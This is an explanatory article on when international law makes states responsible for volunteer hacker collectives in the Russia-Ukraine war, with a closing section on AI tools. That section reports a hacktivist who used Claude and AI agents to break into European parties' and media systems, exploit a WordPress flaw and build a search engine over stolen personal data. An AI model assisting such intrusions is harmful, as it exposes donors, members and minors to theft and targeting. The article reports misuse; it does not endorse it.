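# State responsibility for volunteer hacker collectives that use AI tools

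## What is a volunteer hacker collective, and what is state responsibility?

A volunteer hacker collective is a group of mostly unpaid civilians who attack computer systems for a political or national cause. Journalists and scholars also call the members "hacktivists" or "patriotic hackers". State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what the legal consequences are. It becomes an issue when a collective supports one government by attacking targets in another country, because the injured country may have a claim against that government or only against the hackers.

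The question became pressing on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister for digital transformation, announced on Twitter that Ukraine was creating an "IT army" and linked to a channel on the messaging app Telegram where volunteers would find their tasks. According to Euronews' *Ukraine war* (2022), the channel listed the websites of 31 major Russian businesses and state bodies, including the energy company Gazprom, the oil producer Lukoil and three banks. The first task urged "all IT specialists from other countries" (The Stack, *Ukraine creates "IT Army"*) to use "any vectors of cyber and DDoS attacks" on the sites (Gizmodo, 2022). The channel also called for an attack on an interface of Sberbank, a major Russian bank. Telangana Today, relaying the technology site TechCrunch, reported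 that Sberbank's site was offline and that the call seemed to have worked.

Suppose a web developer in Canada read the task and helped flood the bank's site. The developer probably committed a crime under Russian law, Canadian law or both. Did Ukraine also attack the bank? A Ukrainian minister had publicly asked for volunteers and pointed them to a list of targets that included banks. But the developer was not paid by Ukraine, may never have spoken to a Ukrainian official, and could have ignored the message.

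### Who joins, and what they do

Fedorov used Telegram to appeal to developers, cyber-specialists, designers, copywriters and marketing specialists, according to *Minister Fedorov* (Roschina, 2022). *Civilian hackers in war*, by Rodenhäuser (2026), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that civilian hackers include both security professionals and cyber criminals. Volunteer groups can grow very fast. The Stack counted more than 96,000 subscribers to the Ukrainian channel within hours, and Gizmodo saw 194,000 the next day. By March, *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine* (Väljataga, 2022) put the number who had responded at 300,000. These figures are a poor guide to the number of attackers, since anyone could follow the channel, including journalists and Russian officers.

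Much of what volunteers do is simple. In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, they direct traffic from many machines at a website or service until it fails; it usually recovers when the traffic stops. In a defacement, they break into a website and replace its content, often with a slogan. Data theft takes more skill. Väljataga describes how the IT Army of Ukraine broke into the Kremlin's phone registry, published employees' numbers and urged people to call them and record the conversations. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a group with no government behind it, had gone further shortly before the invasion. They encrypted most of the Belarusian railway's servers, databases and workstations to slow the movement of Russian troops, and by Väljataga's account they stopped trains in Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi.

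Volunteers can also tamper with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and cooling units. This can break machinery or interrupt a town's water supply. Väljataga's examples from the first weeks of the war include a threat of such tampering from the loose hacktivist movement Anonymous, but no actual case.

Observers disagree about how serious a threat these groups pose. Some describe them as cyber vigilantes whose operations need little know-how and are unlikely to have significant effects. Rodenhäuser replies that a small group with modest tools can do serious harm if its target is badly defended or many other services rely on it, especially in wartime, when hospitals are already overwhelmed. He points to reports of attacks on banks, pharmacies, hospitals and railway networks. The Russian group Killnet, for example, reportedly disrupted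 hospital websites temporarily in Ukraine and allied countries.

Governments had dealt with patriotic hackers long before 2022. *Understanding Cyberwarfare* (White, 2018) lists hacking wars over Kosovo in 1999, during the Second Intifada, between India and Pakistan in 2000, and after the Hainan Island incident of 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In 2007 Estonia suffered a wave of attacks, apparently by loosely organised Russian civilians. In 2008 Russian volunteers attacked Georgian websites while Russian troops invaded the country. The Syrian Electronic Army, which emerged in 2011, attacked opponents of the Syrian government and Western websites. President Bashar al-Assad praised it on television as a real army in virtual reality. According to OpenNet Initiative's *New Report on the Syrian Electronic Army*, the group replied that it was honoured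 but had no tie to any government entity. Anonymous declared war on the Islamic State group in 2015.

Ukraine's appeal differed from these in its openness. The Stack described it as arguably the first time a government had asked the public to launch cyberattacks on banks, oil companies and pension funds.

### When a state commits a wrong

The main statement of the law is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 1 makes a state internationally responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Article 2, as it stands in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), defines such an act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

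Attribution and breach can each be present without the other. If Russian military intelligence officers copy files from a Ukrainian ministry, the conduct is Russia's, but a claim under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, fails because that law does not prohibit espionage. If a private hacker shuts down a hospital's systems in support of one side in a war, the hacker violates international humanitarian law and may face prosecution, but no state is responsible for the attack itself unless the hacker's conduct also counts as that state's.

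Harm is not a third element of state responsibility. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, confirmed in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it "whether the act causes harm or not". Damage and its causal link to the act matter when the injured state asks for reparation. A state could therefore still be responsible for an attack that the bank's engineers blocked within a minute, though there would be little to compensate.

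In the bank example, two pieces of conduct need separate treatment. Fedorov's message was the act of a serving minister, and the conduct of any organ of a state counts as the act of that state. Whether Ukraine broke any obligation by sending it is a question about the message. The flooding of the bank was the Canadian developer's act, and there the law starts from the opposite presumption: a state does not answer for what private persons do. Chatham House, the London policy institute, identifies four main grounds for attributing conduct to a state, and a volunteer's attack has to fall under one of them:

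- Article 4 covers organs of the state. Chatham House places the cyber unit of the Estonian Defence League here, as well as the hackers who serve in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.
- Article 5 covers persons or bodies outside the state apparatus that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company with a public security function.
- Article 8 covers persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control; courts disagree about how much control the law requires.
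- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, usually after the event.

A state can also commit a wrong by failing to take reasonable steps against hackers on its territory, if it had a duty to take them. Whether this duty, called due diligence, applies in cyberspace is disputed. Where it does apply, a state can breach it even if the hackers' attack does not count as the state's own act.

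A court can convict a volunteer hacker of an ordinary computer crime, or in grave cases of a war crime, without deciding whether a state was responsible for the attack.

### One attack and three kinds of attribution

"Attribution" has several meanings, and much confusion about cyberattacks comes from mixing them. Technical attribution means using forensic and intelligence evidence to find out which people or machines carried out an attack. Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state or group was behind an attack. Legal attribution means treating a person's conduct as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility. The International Court of Justice, borrowing from the International Law Commission's commentary, describes it as "attaching a given action or omission to a State". The cyberattacks on Georgia in August 2008 raised questions of all three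 kinds.

During the five-day war with Russia, attackers defaced or blocked 54 Georgian news, government and financial websites. White, a US Army cyberspace officer, reports that the average outage lasted two hours and fifteen minutes and the longest six hours. The National Bank of Georgia suspended its electronic services from 8 to 19 August.

The technical evidence pointed first to civilians. Organisers recruited them on Russian-language web forums, chiefly xaker.ru and StopGeorgia.ru, where skilled leaders handed out tools and target lists and less skilled followers carried out the attacks. Investigators at the Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors malicious networks, identified at least six command servers, all of which had been used in earlier DDoS attacks. Some of the hijacked computers also attacked unrelated online shops during the campaign, which suggests that part of the infrastructure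 belonged to ordinary criminals.

The Russian state's ties to these people were harder to establish. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research institute, concluded in 2009 that civilians had carried out the attacks, but news outlets summarised its report differently. Route Fifty's *Russian military, organized crime in on cyberattacks against Georgia* (2009) stressed the cooperation of the Russian military and organised crime. SC Media's *Civilians cyberattacked Georgia in 2008 war* stressed that there was little or no direct state involvement, although the organisers had advance notice of Russian military intentions. The Georgian government's report, *Russian Invasion of Georgia*, argued that the campaign was too large and too well coordinated for independent hackers and traced it to the Russian Business Network, a criminal organisation in St Petersburg. Although Georgia had the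 most reason to accuse Moscow, its report conceded that only a criminal investigation could directly prove the Kremlin's involvement. White wrote ten years after the war that no forensic evidence definitively connected the Russian government to the attacks.

Georgia accused Russia of the attacks without waiting for such proof. The Russian government denied the accusation but said that individuals "in Russia or elsewhere" might have started the attacks on their own initiative, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Georgia-Russia conflict (2008)*. A government can make a political attribution like Georgia's on whatever evidence satisfies it, and the accusation can bring diplomatic pressure or accompany sanctions, but it does not establish that the accused state broke the law.

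White links the absence of definitive technical attribution to the absence of "definitive legal culpability", and the two are connected, but better forensics alone would not have established Russia's legal responsibility. Even if Georgia had known the name and address of every member of StopGeorgia.ru, it would still have needed to show that they acted for Russia in one of the ways the law recognises, most plausibly on its instructions or under its control. Advance notice of an invasion is evidence of contact with someone who knew about it, but it does not prove an order. White thinks the circumstantial evidence strongly suggests that Russia encouraged the hackers, but proving this would not have been enough either, because mild encouragement from a distance does not make private conduct the state's. Georgia would also have had to identify the obligation that an outage of a few hours breached.

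No international court had ruled on such a claim when Chatham House reviewed the field in 2026. It found no inter-state cyber litigation, and no state that had explicitly tied a public attribution to a violation of international law. Yet Chinese and European lawyers agreed in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) that, of the three kinds of attribution, only legal attribution can establish an internationally wrongful act.

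We know who called for the IT Army of Ukraine's attacks on the 31 Russian sites, because a minister did so under his own name. It is much harder to find out which subscribers attacked which site, and from where.

### Why the Articles carry weight without being a treaty

The International Law Commission received its first report on state responsibility in 1956 and finished the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, after work under five successive special rapporteurs, the members who lead the drafting on a topic. The UN General Assembly then "took note" of the Articles but did not turn them into a treaty, so states cannot ratify them and they are not binding in themselves.

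The Articles bind states to the extent that they reflect customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Courts treat much of the text as custom. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice recalled that it had relied on the Articles before and that they reflect custom "in many respects". The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) lists 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles and their commentaries, including references to earlier drafts.

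Bordin (2014) takes up the American lawyer David Caron's observation that the Articles have great authority although states never adopted them as a treaty. Bordin sees a danger in this, since such a text can present a new rule as if it were already law. In the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a statement to the General Assembly's legal committee, the British government makes the related point that the Articles mix existing custom with proposals for its development, and that states still differ over how much of the text is custom. A state that relies on a particular article may therefore have to show that the rule in it binds its opponent. This is easy for some rules, such as the rule that an organ's conduct is the state's conduct, which the Court calls "well-established".

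The Court has also held that the same rules on responsibility apply to every type of wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on special ones. The rules that govern border raids and pollution therefore apply to a DDoS attack even without a cyber treaty.

States have argued for more than two decades about whether to turn the Articles into a convention. Supporters told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2025 that a treaty would bring greater certainty and could add procedures for settling disputes. Opponents, including Britain, feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance and make the law less clear. The committee again postponed the decision, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, and the General Assembly will return to it in 2028.

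## How close are the known groups to governments?

Many of the volunteer hacker collectives in the war between Russia and Ukraine have no known link to a government. In February 2024 a tracker kept by the threat researcher CyberKnow listed 128 active groups, 83 on Russia's side and 45 on Ukraine's. In *Kyber Sprotyv*, Soesanto and Gajos (2024) judged that governments probably controlled or coordinated a handful of them. They call a group state-controlled if a government helps manage its organisation and activities, and state-coordinated if it operates independently but a government steers its operations towards national goals.

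*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a joint advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from 13 other countries. The agencies think that most pro-Russian groups consist of supporters without direct governmental ties, and that some groups receive direct or indirect help from the Russian state. In the Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe*, Justin Sherman describes an opaque web in which some hackers take bribes, some take tasks from the state, and some have nothing to do with the state.

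Placing a group on this scale requires knowing who founded it, who picks its targets, and who supplies its tools and money. The evidence varies a lot. A Ukrainian minister publicly announced the IT Army, whereas much of the information about the Russian groups comes from prosecutors' allegations in US indictments.

### Killnet

Killnet's documented tie to a state is the weakest among the groups described here. It began in early 2022 as a paid service for knocking websites offline, and it took up Russia's cause after the invasion of Ukraine. Its founder, who used the name KillMilk, announced its enemies on Telegram. In October 2022 Killnet's DDoS attacks interrupted the websites of more than a dozen US airports, including Atlanta and Los Angeles, without affecting flights. In January 2023 it attacked the websites of US hospitals.

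The security firm Mandiant reported in July 2023 that it had found no direct evidence that Russian security services directed Killnet or worked with it, although Killnet's choice of victims closely matched Russian interests. That match is weak evidence of state direction, because supporters who follow the news could choose the same victims without orders.

In November 2023 the Russian news site Gazeta.ru identified Killnet's leader, KillMilk, as Nikolai Serafimov, a 30-year-old Russian. Weeks later KillMilk announced his retirement and handed Killnet to Deanon Club, another hacking group. Killnet moved back towards hacking for money. Attacks under the Killnet name may therefore come from different people with different aims, depending on the year.

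### The IT Army of Ukraine

Nobody disputes that the Ukrainian state helped found the IT Army, since Fedorov announced the group himself. Soesanto and Gajos use the IT Army as their example of a state "literally creating a group". Less is known about the people who ran it day to day.

*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), a study led from the University of Cambridge, gives the most detailed account of the IT Army's work. It draws on all 441 announcements on the group's Telegram channel from the channel's creation to 30 June 2022, along with 57,757 replies. A Ukrainian government source confirmed to the researchers that this was the main channel for communicating with civilian volunteers.

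On most days the channel's operators posted new Russian targets in Ukrainian and English, with their web addresses and often their IP addresses, which some attack tools need. Subscribers could suggest targets, but the channel's owner posted most of them. By the end of June the list had reached 3,845 entries. About 80% were in news media, government and public services (including parking and lighting), finance, IT and logistics. The operators sometimes chose a theme to suit the calendar, such as food delivery and entertainment at weekends, when more people were at home.

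The organisers also supplied DDoS programs for individuals and a tool that fetched the day's targets automatically. Another tool let volunteers give the organisers access to their cloud computing accounts for later coordinated attacks, leaving the organisers to decide when to use the computing power and against whom. Nothing in the study suggests that the IT Army paid its volunteers.

In a 2022 report for ETH Zurich, Soesanto argued that alongside its open channel, the IT Army had an in-house team that probably consisted of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff and carried out more complex operations. If this is right, an intelligence officer who broke into a Russian server and a student who flooded a Russian bank with traffic could both have acted in the IT Army's name, despite having very different ties to the Ukrainian government.

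The IT Army's public side shrank quickly. Its operators made 40 announcements on 27 February 2022, but after two weeks they consistently made fewer than ten a day. Subscribers fell from more than 300,000 to roughly 200,000 by early 2023, when the researchers' figures stop. One hacker told Vu and colleagues that friends had first tried to support the IT Army, then moved to the Russian side because they felt badly treated.

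### Kyber Sprotyv

Kyber Sprotyv (Ukrainian for "cyber resistance") has closer ties to a military body, though it presents itself as a volunteer group. It appeared on Telegram on 24 February 2023 and described itself as a team of hacktivists that had cooperated with Ukrainian law enforcement agencies since 2014. It specialises in breaking into private email accounts, and by March 2024 it had entered those of more than 40 Russian or pro-Russian people. Soesanto and Gajos classify 27 of the accounts as clearly military and 15 as civilian or partly civilian.

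Kyber Sprotyv's link to the military is through the National Resistance Center, which Ukraine's Special Operations Forces created in March 2022 to train and coordinate resistance to the occupation. Kyber Sprotyv and the Center have similar names and logos. In its first post, Kyber Sprotyv said it would publish only material no longer of operational value to the Ukrainian special services. Five days later, the Center posted almost the same message with the same picture. Kyber Sprotyv's second post contained the identity documents of a Belarusian war correspondent. The photographs carried the Center's watermark, and the Center had published them about two weeks earlier.

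Soesanto and Gajos offer two readings of the first post. The hackers may give stolen data to the intelligence services and wait for permission to publish it, or the services may give the hackers old data to publish. The watermarked photographs support the idea that material flows from the state to the group, but Kyber Sprotyv also does its own hacking, so it probably flows in both directions.

The clearest example is the case of Colonel Sergey Atroshchenko, who commanded a Russian air regiment. The hackers watched his email for several months. They also posed as an officer of his regiment and persuaded his wife to arrange a photo shoot in which the pilots' wives wore their husbands' uniform jackets, which helped identify the pilots. InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence site, says the group decided to publish the emails after Atroshchenko refused to cooperate with Ukrainian intelligence.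 If so, the intelligence services knew about the hack before the public did and tried to use it.

Kyber Sprotyv may, however, have picked one target itself, out of anger. In July 2023 the Russian fencer Anna Smirnova protested on the piste after a Ukrainian opponent refused to shake her hand, and organisers disqualified the Ukrainian. Kyber Sprotyv then announced that it had Smirnova's mailbox and urged people to search for it. Neither the Center nor InformNapalm published an article on the operation. Most of the group's other targets had military or intelligence value, and Soesanto and Gajos suspect that someone supplied the group with information about them.

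Even after this close study, Soesanto and Gajos could not say exactly how the group cooperates with the government. They refer to a scale of state involvement that the security scholar Jason Healey proposed in 2012. Its ten degrees run from attacks a government tries to stop to attacks that government forces and outside hackers carry out as a single force. Small differences in contact separate a group that a state encourages from one that it coordinates or gives orders to, and analysts have not agreed on how much evidence each label requires.

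A group's ties to its government can also break down. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance had shared stolen Russian data with Ukrainian intelligence since 2016. In February 2020, police and security officers raided the homes of several of its leaders over an intrusion at Odesa airport, which the group denied. The group then suspended its cooperation with the security agencies.

### NoName057(16)

The US government says that employees of a Russian state body run NoName057(16), which emerged in March 2022 and looks like a mass movement of volunteers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced two indictments against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national, one for supporting NoName057(16) and the other for supporting Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. Prosecutors call NoName057(16) "state-sanctioned" and allege that several of its members worked for CISM, a Russian body whose full name is the Center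 for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment. President Putin established the center by order in October 2018, officially to monitor the safety of the internet for young Russians.

CISA and its partners assess that CISM, a state body, created NoName057(16) as a covert project. They also assess that CISM's senior executives and employees customised the group's attack software, paid for its network, ran its Telegram channels and selected its targets, while volunteers supplied their own machines.

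Europol, the European Union's police agency, has named two Russians, Mikhail Burlakov and Maxim Lupin, as the group's main coordinators. Vot Tak, a Poland-based news outlet, found in leaked records that Lupin is CISM's general director and Burlakov his deputy, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards*. Both men deny involvement. Burlakov said European authorities had dragged random people into unclear criminal cases, and an account linked to Lupin's phone number called the accusation a mistake.

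The volunteers decide very little. A recruit contacts the administrators through an automated Telegram account, receives an access key and a server address, enters them into a program called DDoSia and presses "Start". The administrators then send the program a list of sites, which the recruit's device automatically floods with traffic. Researchers at RKS.Global, who analysed the program for Vot Tak, found that one device can send hundreds of thousands or even millions of requests a day.

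Administrators pay participants in dCoin, an internal currency that can be exchanged for cryptocurrency. A participant who makes 500,000 successful requests in a day can earn 50 dCoin, worth 100 roubles (about $1.20). Participants can earn more by adding devices or recruiting others, and they rise through ranks from private to "General Dosi". Telegram advertisements appeal to patriotism and offer easy money, and one promises that recruits will "learn hacking in 15 minutes". The advertisements do not mention that the attacks are crimes, including under Russian law.

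NoName057(16)'s targets follow Russian foreign policy. Before Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025, the group disrupted the websites of Danish political parties, local authorities, police and railway operators. Some polling stations prepared for outages with paper voter lists and camping lanterns, but the elections were not disrupted. Danish military intelligence confirmed that the group was responsible and called the group a tool of Russia's "hybrid war against the West". When the conflict between Israel and Iran escalated in 2026, the group attacked Israeli websites and described the attacks as solidarity with Iran. So hackers who mobilise in Iran's name may have ties to a different government.

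A Europol-led police operation in July 2025 did not stop the attacks. RKS.Global and Vot Tak counted 56,231 attack commands in the eight months before it and 61,666 in the eight months after.

### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and Z-Pentest

Of these groups, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) has the closest alleged tie to a state. According to the indictment, the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" it. Prosecutors say that a person using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which they associate with at least one GRU officer, told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. That person's organisation also paid for criminal services, such as subscriptions to DDoS attacks for hire. At times CARR had more than 100 members, some of them minors, and more than 75,000 Telegram followers.

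CISA and its partners are more cautious. They assess that GRU unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm, was "likely responsible for supporting the creation" of CARR in February or March 2022, and that people suspected of belonging to the unit probably funded CARR's DDoS tools until at least September 2024. They also believe the Telegram channel's creators recruited volunteers so that the attacks could not be traced to the state. Their account supports a GRU role in the group's origin and funding, but the claim that the GRU directed the group comes mainly from the prosecutors. The prosecutors' summary refers to instructions about kinds of victims, which leaves open who chose a particular water plant.

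CARR started by launching DDoS attacks and publicizing data that Russian state hackers had stolen. In late 2023 it moved to industrial control systems and claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms. The hackers searched the internet for machines with exposed remote-access software, guessed the passwords or found that none were set, and changed the settings on the operator's screen, often filming themselves as they did it.

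Prosecutors say that attacks on public water systems in several US states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. One was in Muleshoe, a Texas town of 5,000 where The Kyiv Independent's *How the Kremlin drafted Russia's hackers to attack the West* begins. The Justice Department says that in November 2024 hackers spoiled thousands of pounds of meat at a Los Angeles processing plant and caused an ammonia leak. Prosecutors also accuse the group of attacking US election infrastructure and the websites of nuclear regulators.

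CISA and its partners believe that CARR's administrators became dissatisfied with the GRU's support and funding in September 2024. Together with an administrator from NoName057(16), they founded Z-Pentest, which was "separate from GRU involvement". In the indictment, however, the prosecutors treat CARR and Z-Pentest as two names for one group. The attack on the Los Angeles plant came two months after the reported break, so if the agencies are right, the GRU may have had no part in one of the most damaging incidents in the indictment.

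In June 2025, Z-Pentest announced a partnership with Sandworm, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026). The announcement alone does not establish a tie, because CISA and its partners found that these groups regularly lie about or exaggerate their exploits to win attention, and claiming a link to a famous military unit would attract attention. Z-Pentest has also worked with Sector16, a novice group formed in January 2025. The agencies say only that Sector16's members "may have received indirect support" from the Russian government in exchange for specific operations.

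Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases. The charges carry a maximum of 27 years in prison in the CARR case and five in the NoName057(16) case. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that Polish authorities caught her as she tried to reach Russia with help from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. By its account, she mostly supported the hackers by designing graphics, setting attack videos to hard rock and trading in stolen personal data. The court had scheduled the trials for February and April 2026. In early November 2026 the outlet still described her as facing more than 30 years in prison and reported no verdict, so the claims about the GRU and CISM remain allegations.

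Besides bringing court cases, the United States sanctioned two members of CARR in July 2024: Yuliya Pankratova, whom it called the leader, and Denis Degtyarenko, whom it called a primary hacker.

### Sabotage in Europe

In October 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation into hackers who damage physical equipment in NATO countries. Its cases show that such attacks can be hard to notice, and harder to connect to a government.

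Spanish police arrested Chris Barlati, an Italian writer of conspiracy texts who had sought asylum in Russia, and described him as the coordinator of a cell tied to more than 40 attacks. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, investigators said the campaign was run under the auspices of the Russian government, but the published summaries do not give the evidence for this. Police came to see several equipment failures as parts of the campaign, though the owners had first taken them for technical faults. Crematorium ovens stopped working in Alicante province, equipment for making transformers malfunctioned at a factory in Catalonia and a fire broke out, and two wineries halted work after their climate controls failed and temperatures soared. The summaries also disagree on dates. The New Voice of Ukraine has the incidents ending in the summer of 2025, while Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are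 exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) has them continuing until the summer of 2026.

The attack on the waterworks in the Danish village of Tureby is better documented. In mid-December 2024 someone set the pressure in the control system to zero, and 450 homes lost water. Local workers restarted the pumps. The next day the pressure surged and burst underground pipes. Jan Hansen, who chaired the committee that ran the waterworks, could not log in to the control panel, and when he reached the station he found the pump running out of control. Hansen later admitted that the committee had bought a cheap system and that the password was 1234. The New Voice of Ukraine attributes the attack to a Z-Pentest hacker. The attack came three months after the group's reported break with the GRU.

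In a similar case in April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast, and water ran out for about four hours without injuring anyone. That August Beate Gangås, the head of the Norwegian police security service, publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers.

Sweden's minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, announced in April 2026 that a pro-Russian group with links to Russian security and intelligence services had attacked a heating plant in western Sweden in 2025. Protective systems held, and the attack caused no major disruption. Anna Wieslander, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that Swedish authorities had never before openly attributed such activity to people linked to Russian intelligence. "Links" could mean that an officer in these services funds the group or that one of its members knows an officer.

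Bohlin compared the incident to the December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, which damaged some industrial equipment beyond repair. Polish officials blamed that attack on groups directly linked to Russian services. The attackers hit wind and solar farms and heating plants in a coordinated operation, far beyond what the volunteers in the joint advisory have shown they can do, so the comparison is better evidence of similar targets than of similar attackers.

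### How much have the volunteers achieved?

Vu and colleagues tested the popular idea that civilian hackers were fighting a significant cyberwar. They gathered records from two months before the invasion to four months after it. They collected 274,963 valid defacements from five online archives where hackers submit proof of the websites they have defaced. They also used records of 1.7 million reflected DDoS attacks logged by honeypots. In a reflected attack, the attacker sends requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers flood the victim with replies. Honeypots are decoys that pose as such servers and record the victims, but not the attackers.

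Defacements and DDoS attacks both rose and then fell back. Hackers defaced 209 Russian websites on the day of the invasion, which was 14.5% of the world's recorded defacements that day, up from 0.6% the day before. One person was responsible for 178 of them. Defacements of Ukrainian sites peaked at 69 two days later. The increase in defacements lasted about two weeks. DDoS attacks on Russia picked up six days after the invasion and peaked at 1,137 victims on 6 March, and a wave against Ukraine peaked at 1,296 victims on 31 March. DDoS attacks also fell sharply after about a month.

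Over the whole period, only 2.15% of defacements hit Ukraine or Russia. The messages the hackers left on those sites rarely mentioned the war. Of these messages, 4.85% supported Ukraine, 1.75% supported Russia, and almost half were for amusement or reputation. Two defacers agreed to interviews, one from a Kurdish team and one from a Brazilian team. Neither had strong views on the war, and one said of his part in it, "I join fast and leave fast".

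The researchers also checked whether attackers followed the IT Army's lists. Of the 3,845 targets, only 59 matched a defacement, none on the day the channel promoted them. The lists had more influence on DDoS attacks: 707 of the 2,291 promoted IP addresses, or 31%, appeared among the victims. But few of those attacks came on the day of promotion, with a peak of 22 victims on 19 March. Interest in the channel's instructions also faded. The first guide to attacking the Russian payment system drew 240,000 views in March, and engagement with the guides posted from mid-May was about a quarter of that.

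This is good evidence that the first wave of enthusiasm passed quickly, but the study does not cover everything volunteers did. The decoys detect only reflected attacks, so they would miss traffic that volunteers sent directly from their own computers. The study also leaves out data theft and malware, where a few skilled people can matter more than thousands of beginners. It ends in June 2022, more than a year before CARR began tampering with industrial systems.

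Uren (2025), in *Dumb and Dumber*, reports that, by the US account, CARR's sponsor, the GRU, stopped funding the group's DDoS attacks. Its handler said of the attacks that "it does not cause any damage", and added that if missiles hit Kyiv, Russia would not need them. Uren thinks the attacks on industrial systems were also minor. The spilled water would not fill an Olympic swimming pool, and the other targets included a car wash in Florida and a water fountain in the Netherlands. He also points out that the indictment puts the damage at the meat plant at "more than $5,000". That figure is a poor guide to the real loss, because prosecutors only need to show that the damage exceeded the $5,000 threshold in the US computer crime statute.

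Uren, like the agencies, has a low opinion of the hackers' skill. The agencies found that the groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt and cannot predict what will happen when they change a setting. Uren concludes that it is probably safe to keep laughing at them in the medium term, but the NSA (2025) warned that haphazard attacks can hit unintended victims and cause damage the attackers did not expect. The British security firm Acumen Cyber likewise told Bloomberg that the hackers' recklessness and incompetence made a catastrophic industrial accident more likely.

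## What have AI tools changed in what volunteers can do?

Low skill has limited the damage that groups such as Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) can do, and AI tools could supply some of the knowledge they lack. AI has clearly expanded what one capable hacktivist can do alone, but there is weaker evidence that it turns beginners into capable hackers. Investigators have so far documented few cases of volunteers using AI. Most hackers known to use it are spies, criminals or people who have not been publicly identified.

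The tools range from chatbots that answer questions and write short programs to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps by themselves, using other software, after a person sets the goal. They could help a volunteer hacker collective in four ways:

- Skill: a novice can do what used to need training.
- Scale: one person can run many operations.
- Speed: each operation takes less time.
- Independence: the group needs less from a state.

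Each effect can occur without the others. A tool may save an expert time but be useless to a beginner. A group that works faster may still rely on an intelligence service for money or targets.

### One hacktivist and 42 targets

In the best-documented case of a volunteer using AI, a single French-speaking hacktivist in the spring of 2026 used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the hacktivist had 42 targets and broke into the systems of at least 14. The stolen databases totalled 12 to 26 gigabytes and included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors.

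The hacktivist used a group of AI agents to scout the targets, review code and check findings. Claude also helped exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, including national health identifiers. Visitors could search it by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

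Anthropic observed this work on its own service, so its account of what the AI did is more reliable than an outside firm's would be. It has weaker evidence for its claim that the case shows AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats (APTs), the security industry's term for skilled groups, usually tied to states, that stay inside their targets' networks for long periods. Establishing that would require knowing what the same person could have done without Claude. Someone who can manage several AI agents and run a search engine over tens of millions of records may already have been a good programmer.

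### AI in attacks on Russia

*Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, describes a cruder use of AI by a group that has attacked Russian government agencies, hospitals, energy companies and shops since early 2025. On the group's server, BI.ZONE found three short programs for keeping control of a victim's computer. It attributed them to AI because the code had detailed comments and readable variable names, and nobody had tried to disguise it. Oleg Skulkin, who heads BI.ZONE's threat intelligence team, took this as a sign that the AI available to attackers was "quite standard and primitive".

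Forbidden Hyena only loosely fits the definition of a volunteer hacker collective. BI.ZONE calls the group's members hacktivists, but they aimed to encrypt their victims' systems and demand a ransom. BI.ZONE reports that purely ideological attacks fell from 20% of the total in the first half of 2025 to 12% in the second, as hacktivists increasingly turned to extortion.

BI.ZONE put the share of AI-assisted attacks on Russian companies in 2025 below 1%. That is probably a minimum, because a careful hacker can delete comments like those that revealed Forbidden Hyena's use of AI. www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the monitoring centre of the company Spikatel, which reported that attackers used AI tools in about 16% of attacks on Russia's financial sector between January and April 2026. The two figures cannot be used to measure growth, because they come from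 different firms and cover different industries. Spikatel's figure may also include fraud with AI-written messages or fake voices, which does not require breaking into a system.

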